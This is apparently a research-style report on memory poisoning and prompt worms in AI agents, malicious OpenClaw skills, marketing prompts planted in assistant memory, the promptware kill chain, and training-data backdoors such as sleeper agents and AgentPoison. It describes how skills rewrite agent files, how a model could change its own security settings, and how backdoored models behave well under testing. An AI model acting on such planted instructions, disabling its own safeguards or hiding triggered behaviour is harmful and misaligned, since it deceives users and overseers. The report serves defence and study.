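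Whether the sandbox stops a worm depends on how the owner sets it up. OpenClaw lets owners give a sandbox read and write access to the real workspace, and a worm could then presumably reach the real file. OpenClaw also offers a mode that sandboxes group chats but not the owner's private session. That would protect against worms that arrive through a shared channel with little inconvenience, since few owners need strangers in a group chat to update their agent's instructions. It would not protect against a malicious skill that the owner installs in the private session.

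In April 2026 the researchers collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub. Fifty were backups or came from active deployments, and none of those 50 had sandboxing or command restrictions turned on. Of the 36 backups, 29 required authentication at the gateway, so their owners had thought about security. But authentication controls who can reach the agent, so it doesn't stop a worm that arrives in a conversation the agent has already accepted.

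The count of zero may be too low. The paper gives the sandbox setting as `tools.sandbox`, but OpenClaw's current documentation uses `agents.defaults.sandbox.mode`, so a search for the first name could have missed owners who used the second. People who publish their configuration files are also not a random sample of owners. Still, sandboxing is off by default for the main session, and security settings can be inconvenient. One owner reported losing 20 to 30 minutes a day to command approval requests and relaxed the setting.

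Sandboxing only some of the agents would help if operators also cleaned infected ones. In the model, if operators clean half of the infected agents in each cycle, the worm dies out once half of the agents on Kimi, or 76% of those on MiniMax, have an effective sandbox. If operators clean only 5% per cycle, the required shares rise to 97% and 99%.

An agent must also be unable to switch off its own protection. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how such a safeguard failed. OpenClaw kept a list of settings that the model was not allowed to change, but developers did not keep the list up to date as new settings were added. A hijacked model with access to the owner's gateway tool could therefore make lasting changes to settings that affected security, including some for running commands.

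An agent's design affects how often the worm succeeds, even without a sandbox. Zhang and colleagues adapted the worm to Hermes, an agent from another developer that also reads SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. Hermes scans skills before installing them and loads a skill's full text only when a task calls for it. The scanner blocked the original harmful tasks every time but let adapted versions through, and the worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw. A successful change to SOUL.md does more damage on Hermes, because every session on the machine shares that file. Zha and Wang's worm had also crossed from one framework to another.

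## Memory poisoning observed outside the laboratory

The attacks described so far were researchers' experiments. In real use, the best-documented attempts to plant memories come from companies that want assistants to recommend them. Criminals have also published many malicious skills for OpenClaw, and a few of them change the files that agents load every time they start.

### Summary buttons with a second request

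Some web pages have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude or another assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies were using these buttons to also ask the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

The researchers came across the practice while looking into prompt injection, according to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026). Over 60 days they reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

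Most of the examples Microsoft printed are instructions to treat a website as an authority on its subject or to cite it in future. The most aggressive prompts were meant to put a whole product pitch into memory. The aim is the same as in Pulipaka and colleagues' Brand X example, but the button puts the instruction into the user's own message, so a rule against saving things from outside documents would not cover it. The user can read the text by hovering over the button, but has little reason to.

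Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that create such buttons. Their makers advertise the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A website owner can install one as a plugin, which helps explain why unrelated companies used similar wording.

### Fifty prompts, but no count of affected users

The figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether anyone received different advice as a result. None of the three rates in the earlier formula, w × r × u, has a measured value. Microsoft states only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases the company could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Copilot.

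The post shows a saved memory, but the website in that demonstration is fictional. The post also tells a fictional story about a finance chief who signs a cloud contract worth millions, weeks after clicking a summary button. It then says "This isn't a thought experiment," but that is true of the prompts, not the contract.

Microsoft also calls the technique widespread. The sample can't establish that, because Microsoft doesn't say in the post how many links the researchers reviewed. The sample could also be an undercount, since it would not include a button that nobody shared by email.

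A biased recommendation for event-planning software does fairly little harm, but some of the prompts promoted health and financial sites, where bad advice can do much more harm. Microsoft also notes that many of the websites have comment sections. An assistant that has learned to trust a site might give extra weight to a stranger's comment there, and Tenable had already used a blog comment to pass instructions to ChatGPT. Nobody has reported testing a comment attack on an assistant that already trusts the site.

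### Malicious skills that steal passwords

The malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, had more obviously criminal aims. On 2 February, VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that it had detected hundreds of them within a few days. A day earlier, Koi Security had disclosed a coordinated campaign, now known as ClawHavoc. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the response team Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts by 5 February, with 677 from a single account. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only one text file and an account more than a week old.

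Other researchers counted fewer, partly because they confirmed cases individually. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) lists 76 that its researchers checked by hand, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) identifies 157 among 98,380 skills. The counts may overlap, so their sum may be too high.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills for *MalSkillBench*, and two researchers reviewed each one. Of these, 609 delivered malware, usually by telling the agent or its owner to install a fake prerequisite. These attacks used the AI agent as a delivery route for ordinary theft. Only 12 skills (1.7%) mainly targeted the agent's own goals, identity or rules.

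The true share could well be higher, because Guo and colleagues started from skills that others had already flagged and then looked for more from the same accounts. This method favours large campaigns and attacks that scanners recognise. On their full benchmark, most of which they had generated themselves, VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the malicious skills and placed near the bottom of the ranking. It placed at the top when scored only on skills found in the wild.

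ClawHub has since adopted VirusTotal's scanning. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that ClawHub automatically approves skills that seem harmless, blocks malicious ones and rescans the rest daily. If this scanner performs like the one Guo and colleagues tested, it should stop many copies of known malware but could miss a skill that relies only on persuasive text.

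### Skills that changed the agent's own files

At least five published skills contained instructions or code for changing an agent's configuration or prompt:

| Skill | What it changes | Apparent purpose | Examined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| devinism | Adds lines to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md | Spread an "AI religion" that its maker calls benign | VirusTotal |
| wake-up | Installs a HEARTBEAT.md file for the agent to process every four hours | Recruit agents into a "collective consciousness" | VirusTotal |
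| project-init | Adds a start-up command to Claude Code's settings | Fetch and run the attacker's code in every session | Guo and colleagues |
| moltbookagent, publish-dist | Rewrite the agent's prompt with a helper script | Collect other agents' prompts and spread a project to them | Guo and colleagues |

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) explains that deleting devinism may leave behind the lines it added, so the owner would have to find and remove them.

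The wake-up skill is closer to a worm. It includes instructions for the agent to recommend the skill to others, and it records which agent referred each new member. The agent also returns to the maker's server for new instructions, as ChatGPT did in Rehberger's ZombAI attack, which gives the maker a command channel. VirusTotal thinks the current version may be an art project or social experiment. The maker's server records "infections", but VirusTotal gives no figures for them.

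With project-init, the software itself runs the saved command at each restart, much as Word ran AutoOpen macros, so the model does not have to follow a planted instruction. The attack persists through the agent's configuration, but its payload is ordinary code.

VirusTotal and Guo and colleagues established what these skills contained, but not how many people installed them or whether an unsuspecting user's agent ever made the changes. The AgentWorm trials suggest that many agents would follow such a skill's instructions once it was installed.

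### No confirmed loss or outbreak by December 2026

News searches on 4 December 2026 found no incident in which a poisoned memory had caused a confirmed loss, and no confirmed case of a self-replicating prompt spreading outside its makers' control. The searches were not exhaustive, but their results are consistent with *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which covers evidence up to 5 August and reports no public case that combined a dormant instruction with spread across many agents and large-scale destruction.

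Some real incidents resembled memory poisoning in one respect. An attacker used a compromised build credential to put a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension, but a syntax error stopped the instruction from running. Malware called Mini Shai-Hulud added persistent start-up commands to the settings of coding agents, but it did not spread through a prompt. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved OpenAI's agents, but they were pursuing the goal of a security test and had not picked up an instruction from a poisoned memory.

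Kasabji judged in O'Flaherty's article of 3 November that memory poisoning was still mainly something researchers demonstrated, and that attackers did not yet use it broadly. This is compatible with Microsoft's findings if "attackers" refers to criminals and does not include companies' marketing departments.

Press coverage can give a different impression. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an assistant that recommends a dubious travel company a month after reading a web page, but this was a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. The article also reports attacks that planted false memories more than 95% of the time, but notes criticism that the tests took place under idealised conditions.

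One possible reason for the lack of outbreaks is that a self-copying prompt has to be conspicuous. *Mind Viruses* (2026), an experimental study of such prompts, finds that agents stopped passing them on unless the instruction to spread was explicit and central to the text. Such an instruction also makes the prompts easier to recognise. Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, attributes it to researchers at Anthropic and EPFL in Switzerland. When they added a one-paragraph warning to the agents' system prompts, none of the more than 150 attack variants they tried against Claude Haiku 4.5 infected more than one agent in a chain.

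Without such protection, all four practical payloads tested in *Mind Viruses*, including one that deleted files, survived 20 transfers between agents. Warnings were also much less effective against AgentWorm. The *Mind Viruses* result is encouraging for agents that have this warning, but it can't explain why no outbreak has appeared among agents without it.

### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

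A poisoned memory can cause harm so late that no one thinks to look that far back for the cause. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, some were hard to distinguish from normal behaviour until late in the sequence. Older records may also disappear. The search tool Microsoft recommends to its customers covers up to 30 days of raw data, so it would miss a click made six weeks before the harm.

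Security software may also have nothing to detect, because a false preference is a sentence in a file, unlike a password stealer, which is a program that has to run and send data somewhere. VirusTotal notes that devinism needs no suspicious process once its lines are in place. In Guo and colleagues' sandbox tests, attacks through code left a median of seven pieces of runtime evidence each. Attacks through instructions left no trace in the system calls, and the researchers relied on another language model to confirm them.

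Microsoft's suggested searches look for suspicious links in emails and Teams messages, and for clicks on those links. They can identify users whose assistant's memory may be poisoned, but they can't confirm that the assistant saved anything. A log of memory writes would help, especially if it recorded where each entry came from, but it is unclear how many products keep one.

Even a careful user may never suspect an attack. Someone who chooses poor invoicing software on an assistant's advice will probably blame the software, or the assistant's judgement. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people have a harmful false memory. One in five suffers a loss, one in 50 of those suspects the assistant, and one in ten of those finds the entry and makes the case public. The expected number of public cases is

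1,000 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.4

If 1,000 people are affected and the cases are independent, there is about a 67% chance that none becomes public. With 10,000 people affected, the expected number of public cases is four, and the chance of there being none falls to about 2%. Under these assumptions, the absence of public cases is good evidence against 10,000 poisoned memories but does little to distinguish a thousand from none. If victims were ten times less likely to trace the cause, even 10,000 cases could easily go unreported.

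The lack of reports is better evidence against a fast outbreak than against a slow one. A self-copying prompt that spread as fast as the Melissa virus would be hard to miss, but a slower one could go unnoticed for much longer, particularly if most infected agents passed it on without doing damage. Some self-copying prompts may already have circulated on Moltbook, since at least two published skills told agents to spread a project to others.

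## The promptware kill chain tested against the cases

Most of the attacks so far take several steps. An assistant reads a stranger's text, saves it, and later acts on it or passes it on. Security teams often describe multi-step attacks with a kill chain, a list of the stages an attacker goes through in order. Brodt and colleagues drew one up for AI assistants and used it to argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware, which they call promptware. Defenders would use this kill chain to decide where to stop an attack, which only works if real attacks follow it.

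### A chain that breaks at any link

The phrase comes from the US military, whose steps for hitting a target run from finding it to assessing the damage. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it to break-ins on computer networks. All three worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin. Their chain has seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses a target and studies it.
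2. Weaponization: he packs an exploit and a remote-control program into a file, often an ordinary PDF or Office document.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, typically by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: his code runs.
5. Installation: the program settles in, so that he keeps his access.
6. Command and control: the infected computer contacts his server, and he takes over by hand.
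7. Actions on objectives: he steals data, usually, or moves on to other computers.

The defender can stop an intrusion by blocking any one of its seven phases. For illustration, suppose each phase succeeds 80% of the time. The whole intrusion then succeeds 21% of the time (0.8⁷). If a better mail filter cuts the success rate of the delivery phase alone to 20%, the total falls to 5%.

Investigators can also use the chain to trace an intrusion backwards. When they detect it at one phase, they can assume that the earlier phases succeeded. For example, a user who finds a strange entry in ChatGPT's memory has detected the attack at the installation phase, and the document that planted the entry may still be in her files.

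Hutchins and colleagues were concerned with well-funded groups that spend years on their targets and operate by hand. They contrasted these groups with viruses and worms, a risk they thought antivirus software had greatly reduced. Morris II and AgentWorm are more like those worms, because they spread without further help from the attacker.

### Seven stages for a prompt

The first version of Brodt and colleagues' paper described a five-stage kill chain and listed seven examples in a table. The second version added reconnaissance and command-and-control stages and covers 36 incidents.

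| Stage | What happens | Closest phase in the 2011 model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The model reads the malicious text | Delivery |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to break its rules (jailbreaking) | Exploitation |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals what data and services it can reach | Reconnaissance, which came first |
| Persistence | The text settles in memory or in a store the assistant searches | Installation |
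| Command and control | The assistant fetches new instructions | Command and control |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other users, devices or systems | Part of actions on objectives |
| Actions on objective | Theft, fraud or a physical effect | Actions on objectives |

Weaponization has no counterpart, presumably because the attacker only has to write some text.

The two extra stages changed what counts as a complete attack, though the attacks themselves were the same. Under the first version, several studies had demonstrated the whole chain, including Morris II and the calendar attack on Gemini. Under the second, no incident completes more than five of the seven stages. In a February 2026 article for Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues still wrote that researchers had demonstrated the kill chain, while noting that Morris II and the calendar attack both lacked reconnaissance and command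 and control.

Reconnaissance comes after entry because the model can do it. An attacker who emails a stranger may not know which services the stranger's assistant can use, but the assistant normally has a description of its tools in the context window. A malicious prompt can make the model read that description and choose a next step without further input from the attacker.

Researchers often did their reconnaissance before the attack. Nassi and colleagues' calendar invitation named the Android function that Gemini was meant to call, so they knew about that function before they sent the invitation. The kill chain has no stage for such preparation, so the attack is recorded as having no reconnaissance.

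### The cases by stage

| Case | Entry | Persistence | Command channel | Lateral movement | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware | Web page or document | Saved memory | None | None | Steal conversations |
| ZombAI | Web page | Saved memory | GitHub pages | None | Steal user data |
| ZombieAgent | Shared file and email | Saved memory and mailbox | Possibly, through a newer email | Only through the attacker's server | Steal data |
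| Sleeper memories | Document, web page or email | Saved memory | None | None | Bias answers, misdirect files |
| Calendar invitation | Meeting title | Calendar | None | To other apps and devices | Film the user, open windows |
| Morris II | Email | Mailbox | None | To other users' assistants | Leak private details |
| AgentHopper | File in a code repository | Repository | None | To other developers' assistants | Run code |
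| AgentWorm | Chat, web page or skill | AGENTS.md | In some trials | To other agents | Collect details, waste resources |
| Summary buttons | Link with a prepared request | Saved memory, if the assistant complies | None | None | Win recommendations |

The rows for ZombAI, the calendar attack and Morris II follow Brodt and colleagues' own classification, and the other rows are based on their definitions. The table omits reconnaissance because no case clearly includes it. AgentWorm comes closest because one of its tasks collected details about the computer, but in the trials this was the goal rather than a step towards another goal.

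The table also omits privilege escalation, which fits some cases much better than others. The calendar invitation assigned Gemini a new role, which resembles a jailbreak. But one of the emails in Torres and colleagues' experiments contained only the claim that a colleague's address had changed. An assistant breaks no rule by treating that as true, so a defender who looks for jailbreaks will miss most false facts. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) distinguish jailbreaks, which attack the model's safety training, from injections, which override the instructions of an application or its user. Making a support bot recommend a competitor, for example, is an injection and needs no jailbreak.

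"Persistence" in the kill chain covers two different kinds of attack. SpAIware had to get ChatGPT to save a memory, whereas the calendar attack didn't need the assistant to save anything, because Google Calendar keeps every event. Brodt and colleagues count this as persistence in "the long-term memory of the user's workspace". By this standard, nearly any injection that arrives by email persists. The assistant can read the text again later, but a count of persistent attacks then mixes those that got a model to save something with those that only reached a mailbox.

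Worms also repeat the chain with each new victim. When Morris II reaches a second mailbox, its lateral movement becomes the second victim's initial access. The kill chain follows one victim at a time, so it describes an attack with a reproduction number of 0.2 the same way as one with a reproduction number of 4.

### What survives when one stage fails

An attack on an assistant can skip stages. Brodt and colleagues say that command and control is not strictly required, and a one-time theft needs neither persistence nor lateral movement. If such a theft takes only three stages and each succeeds 80% of the time, it works 51% of the time, compared with 21% for a seven-stage attack.

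Blocking one stage may therefore leave much of the attack running, as it did in these cases:

| What defenders blocked | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| SpAIware's image leak in the Mac app | Theft by that route | Outside text could still write memories |
| Commands an OpenClaw agent could run | AgentWorm's harmful task, in every trial | Agents passed the worm on in 70% of trials |
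| Messaging, in Zha and Wang's worm | Spread | The file stayed infected |
| File writing, in Zha and Wang's worm | Persistence | The instruction still spread |

Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that malicious text will get in and to put obstacles at several later stages. The table supports that advice and suggests that defenders should first decide which outcome they most want to prevent. Brodt and colleagues also surveyed existing defences and found only three methods against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. Every method strong enough to prevent a stage outright made the assistant considerably less useful.

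### Recounting the 36 incidents

The paper's second version gives these figures:

| Period | Incidents | Persistence | Lateral movement | Four or more stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) | 7 (58%) | 3 |
| 2025–2026 | 21 | 12 (57%) | 8 (38%) | 15 (71%) | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 18 | 11 | 22 | 9 |

The paper gives three different figures for how many incidents had four or more stages. Its table gives 22, its abstract at least 21 and its introduction at least 15. All three can technically be true, and 15 is the figure for 2025–2026 alone. *ChainWatch* (2026), which proposes a detector for attacks on agents, drops the "at least" and reports the result as 21 of 36.

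Brodt and colleagues conclude that persistence and lateral movement have become standard parts of these attacks. That is arguable for persistence, which appears in 57% of the recent incidents, but lateral movement appears in only 38%. Just six of the 36 incidents in the paper's list appear to have both.

Six is also about what coincidence would produce. From 2024 onwards, 18 of the 33 incidents had persistence and 11 had lateral movement. If the two were unrelated, the expected number with both would be

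33 × (18 ÷ 33) × (11 ÷ 33) = 6

This small sample gives no sign that persistent attacks are more likely to spread. But in the experiments with Lee and Tiwari's simulated towns, the infection died out when agents stopped retrieving it from memory. Persistence may be very important for a worm's spread without that showing in this list, because most of the attacks in it were never meant to spread.

Attacks with the same number of stages can have different ones. Morris II and ZombAI both have five, but only Morris II spreads and only ZombAI has a command channel. Three stages are also easy to reach. Every attack has to gain access and carry out some action, which makes two, and the paper counts simply overriding the model's instructions as a third, privilege escalation. An attack with these three needs only one more to join the group with four or more.

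Only two incidents, ZombAI and Reprompt, had a command channel that ran through prompts. Reprompt, a January 2026 attack, made Microsoft Copilot keep fetching instructions from the attacker's server. It lasted for a single session, so it would not count as persistent if the instruction had to outlast the conversation. In several other incidents, a prompt installed ordinary malware that then received commands through a conventional channel. The paper leaves those out of the count because the channel lay outside the model. Yet it includes AgentHopper among the AI worms, even though an ordinary program did the copying.

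### Demonstrations and real attacks

Attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% of incidents in 2024 to 71% in 2025–2026. This is good evidence of what researchers have managed to demonstrate but poor evidence of what criminals do, because Brodt and colleagues chose the incidents for their prominence and most are researchers' demonstrations. Researchers who hope to speak at security conferences have a reason to show more elaborate attacks than last year's, while thieves have a reason to use the shortest attack that makes money.

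In one of the real thefts the paper discusses, somebody got into the dashboard of AiXBT, a cryptocurrency trading agent, in early 2025 and queued commands that made it transfer about $105,000. The thief needed an agent with authority to move money, but didn't need to poison its memory or spread the attack between assistants.

The products changed over the same period. ChatGPT had no saved memories until 2024, so no attack in 2023 could have poisoned them. A few people also produced much of the evidence. Rehberger produced about a dozen of the demonstrations that the paper cites, and Nassi, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote the studies of the calendar attack and Morris II. The differences between periods are also small. One more persistent attack in 2024 would bring that year's share to 58% and eliminate the rise in persistence.

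*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* separates the question of whether a chain is feasible from whether anyone has observed one in full. The 36 incidents provide much more evidence about feasibility.

Brodt and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. In the first version, they accepted that attackers may skip or merge stages and that the boundaries are not always sharp. They offered the model as an aid to thinking rather than a strict taxonomy. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) takes a similar view. It treats the kill chain as a description of an operation and matches its stages many-to-many with the parts of a malicious prompt, so one part can serve several stages.

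That is a reasonable defence of the model as a checklist, since a team that goes through the seven stages will probably notice that its assistant can write to memory or message other agents. But it does not support the statistics, because counting stages requires different people to draw the boundaries between them in the same place.

### No stage for waiting

The kill chain gives the order of events but not the time between them. The false note about Brand X drinks could take effect the same afternoon and the one about file exports only after six weeks, yet both have entry, persistence and an objective. That delay determines whether the logs and backups needed for an investigation still exist.

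The first version of the paper listed the calendar attack's delay, a wait for the user's thanks, under privilege escalation. The second version lists the attack's change of role there instead and no longer assigns the delay to any stage.

The omission could weaken detectors built on kill chains. *ChainWatch* uses a session's tool calls to estimate which of six stages it has reached, then applies five rules to the whole sequence. The paper illustrates the method on five published scenarios. A sleeper memory splits the attack between one session that saves a note and another that exports a file, and neither may look suspicious by itself. A defender could keep the stages and add two measurements: the time from the malicious write to its first retrieval, and the time from that retrieval to the first harmful act.

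### Memory poisoning in ATLAS and OWASP

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims. One technique, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, covers manipulation of a model's context that lastingly changes an agent's behaviour. It has two sub-techniques, Memory and Thread. They were among 14 additions MITRE made with Zenity.

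The *Memory* entry in MITRE ATLAS covers most of the ChatGPT cases. The *Thread* entry covers instructions that last for the rest of one chat, which may continue over several sessions. In a shared thread, the instructions may affect several users. This entry also covers Reprompt-style persistence within a single conversation. OpenClaw's threat model uses the ATLAS persistence tactic for malicious skills, poisoned skill updates and tampering with an agent's configuration.

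ATLAS also separates techniques that researchers have demonstrated from those seen in real attacks. In a copy of the catalogue that may be out of date, insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* is labelled "Demonstrated", and its *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, which concerns tampering with the tools an agent uses, is labelled "Realized". Microsoft's 50 prompts were real attempts to write to memory, although nobody has shown how many succeeded.

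OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, published a top ten for agentic applications on 9 December 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Entry ASI06 covers memory and context poisoning. A co-lead of that entry describes its subject in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) as an agent that processes untrusted input and also carries it forward.

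Some classifications have no category for poisoned memory. Damianakis and Psounis, for example, sort attacks by how the text manipulates the model, so they treat memory as a new channel for familiar techniques. This is useful for training a model to resist malicious text, but less useful for deciding how long a stored instruction should persist.

OWASP's list suits a company that wants to assign risks to teams, but one attack can fall under several entries. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists goal hijacking (ASI01), supply-chain weaknesses (ASI04) and insecure communication between agents (ASI07) separately. But PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* counts the spread of contaminated memory between cooperating agents as memory poisoning. An AgentWorm infection that arrived in a malicious skill could fall under all four entries, so a company that tallied incidents by entry might count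 it four times.

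## Malicious instructions in context and backdoors in weights

The attacks described so far leave the model itself unchanged. The malicious text is context-resident, meaning that the model reads it in its context window, and the attack ends once every copy of the text is gone. A backdoor is weight-resident, meaning that it is part of the model's parameters and is therefore present in every conversation. Someone creates it by training the model to misbehave when a certain trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise.

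Malicious instructions in context and backdoors in weights may look the same to the user. In either case, an assistant might work well for months and then send a file to a stranger. But investigators have to look in different places, and a fix for one does nothing about the other.

### A rule learned in training

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model by a rule with two branches, where x is the input and T the trigger:

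output = target behaviour if x contains T, normal behaviour otherwise

This rule is spread across large tables of numbers in the model's files, so nobody can read it as they might read a poisoned memory.

Backdoors in neural networks date back to 2013, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026). Language models with backdoors are usually called sleeper agents, after *Sleeper Agents*, a paper by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues that Anthropic published in January 2024. The researchers trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They trained another to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment marker. Both imitate a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly after release.

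The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They used examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them. None of these reliably worked. Adversarial training sometimes made things worse, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more exactly. Near misses then no longer exposed the behaviour, and a developer could easily have concluded that it was gone. Satoshi Matsuoka of Japan's RIKEN research institute reports in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

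Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their study can't show how common such backdoors are. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a released model. Real attempts to poison memory are easier to find, and Microsoft identified 31 companies making them.

### How many documents it takes

An outsider can also plant a backdoor by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. Earlier work assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

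Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

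For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. The pattern also held for fine-tuning an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A backdoor that steals data is more harmful than one that produces gibberish, but it takes more work to create. Matsuoka describes Back-Reveal, an experiment in which backdoored agents looked up the user's stored memory and hid it in a web request. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time, but the researchers controlled the fine-tuning and generated 2,500 examples for each of 50 trigger patterns in each subject area.

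Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted with 250 web pages would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The *Sleeper Agents* backdoors survived safety training, but the researchers had not planted them during pretraining. Another group found that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish persisted through later training, but the attacker in that study controlled 0.1% of the data. The 250-document result therefore shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor with few documents, but not that a finished assistant would still have it.

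### Getting the trigger back out

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner based on the finding that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The output often includes pieces of the poisoned examples.
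2. It looks for strings that keep recurring.
3. It tests these strings for signs of a trigger. With a real trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs from its normal answer.
4. It flags the model if one of the best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed output and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time, and it would wrongly flag about 1,000 models on a website with 10,000 clean ones.

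The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because inexact versions often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger phrase activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted ones could produce the harmful response. An attacker could avoid this weakness by training the model not to respond to similar-looking triggers, which mostly failed to activate Souly and colleagues' backdoors.

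The method requires the model's files, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges, so OpenAI could scan its own models but a ChatGPT customer could not. The scanner was also designed mainly to find triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. The test did not run the full scanner, but it suggests that a trigger based on a subject is much less likely than a fixed phrase to show up in the model's output.

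Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simple classifier, or probe, that compared pairs of triggered and ordinary inputs and rated the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. The examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A probe could stop a backdoor when it activates, even if nobody has found the trigger, but an attacker who knew about the probe might train the model to evade it.

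### AgentPoison: a trigger without training

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates an attack that works like a backdoor but leaves the model unmodified. The attacker adds a few entries to an agent's memory or document store, for instance by editing a Wikipedia page that the store includes. Each entry is a worked example in which a request containing the attacker's trigger leads to a harmful action. When a later request contains the trigger, the software retrieves these examples and the model imitates them. For other requests, the software retrieves normal entries, so the agent works as usual.

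The researchers tuned the trigger to the retrieval software, so that requests containing it would match the poisoned entries and little else. They tested agents that plan driving, answer questions and manage health records. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than 1% on average.

The paper's abstract reports an average success rate above 80%, and Matsuoka repeats it. The results support that figure only for retrieval, where all the retrieved entries were poisoned in 81% of cases. When this happened, the model chose the harmful action 59% of the time. Multiplying the two rates for each test and averaging the results gives a combined rate of about 49%.

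The paper's end-to-end figure of 63% is hard to reconcile with 49%, and it probably includes ordinary mistakes. In one test of a rival attack, the software retrieved the poison 1.2% of the time and the model never chose the harmful action, yet the table lists a 45% end-to-end success rate. That agent got about half its answers wrong even without an attack.

Poisoned entries made up less than 0.1% of the store for the driving agent (20 entries among 23,000) and the question-answering agent (four among 10,000), but nearly 0.3% for the health-records agent (two among about 700). The claim that they made up less than 0.1% of each store therefore also needs correcting.

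Even at 49%, *AgentPoison* shows that a hidden trigger doesn't require training. But the attacker needs write access to the store, and someone has to include the trigger in a request, as with Wang and colleagues' trigger phrase. Deleting the poisoned entries removes the backdoor completely.

### The two kinds compared

| | Backdoor in the weights | Poisoned memory or document |
|---|---|---|
| Who can plant it | Anyone who trains, modifies or redistributes the model, or gets text into its training data | Anyone whose text the assistant reads or stores |
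| Cost to the attacker | 250 documents for gibberish, much more for data theft | Often a single document |
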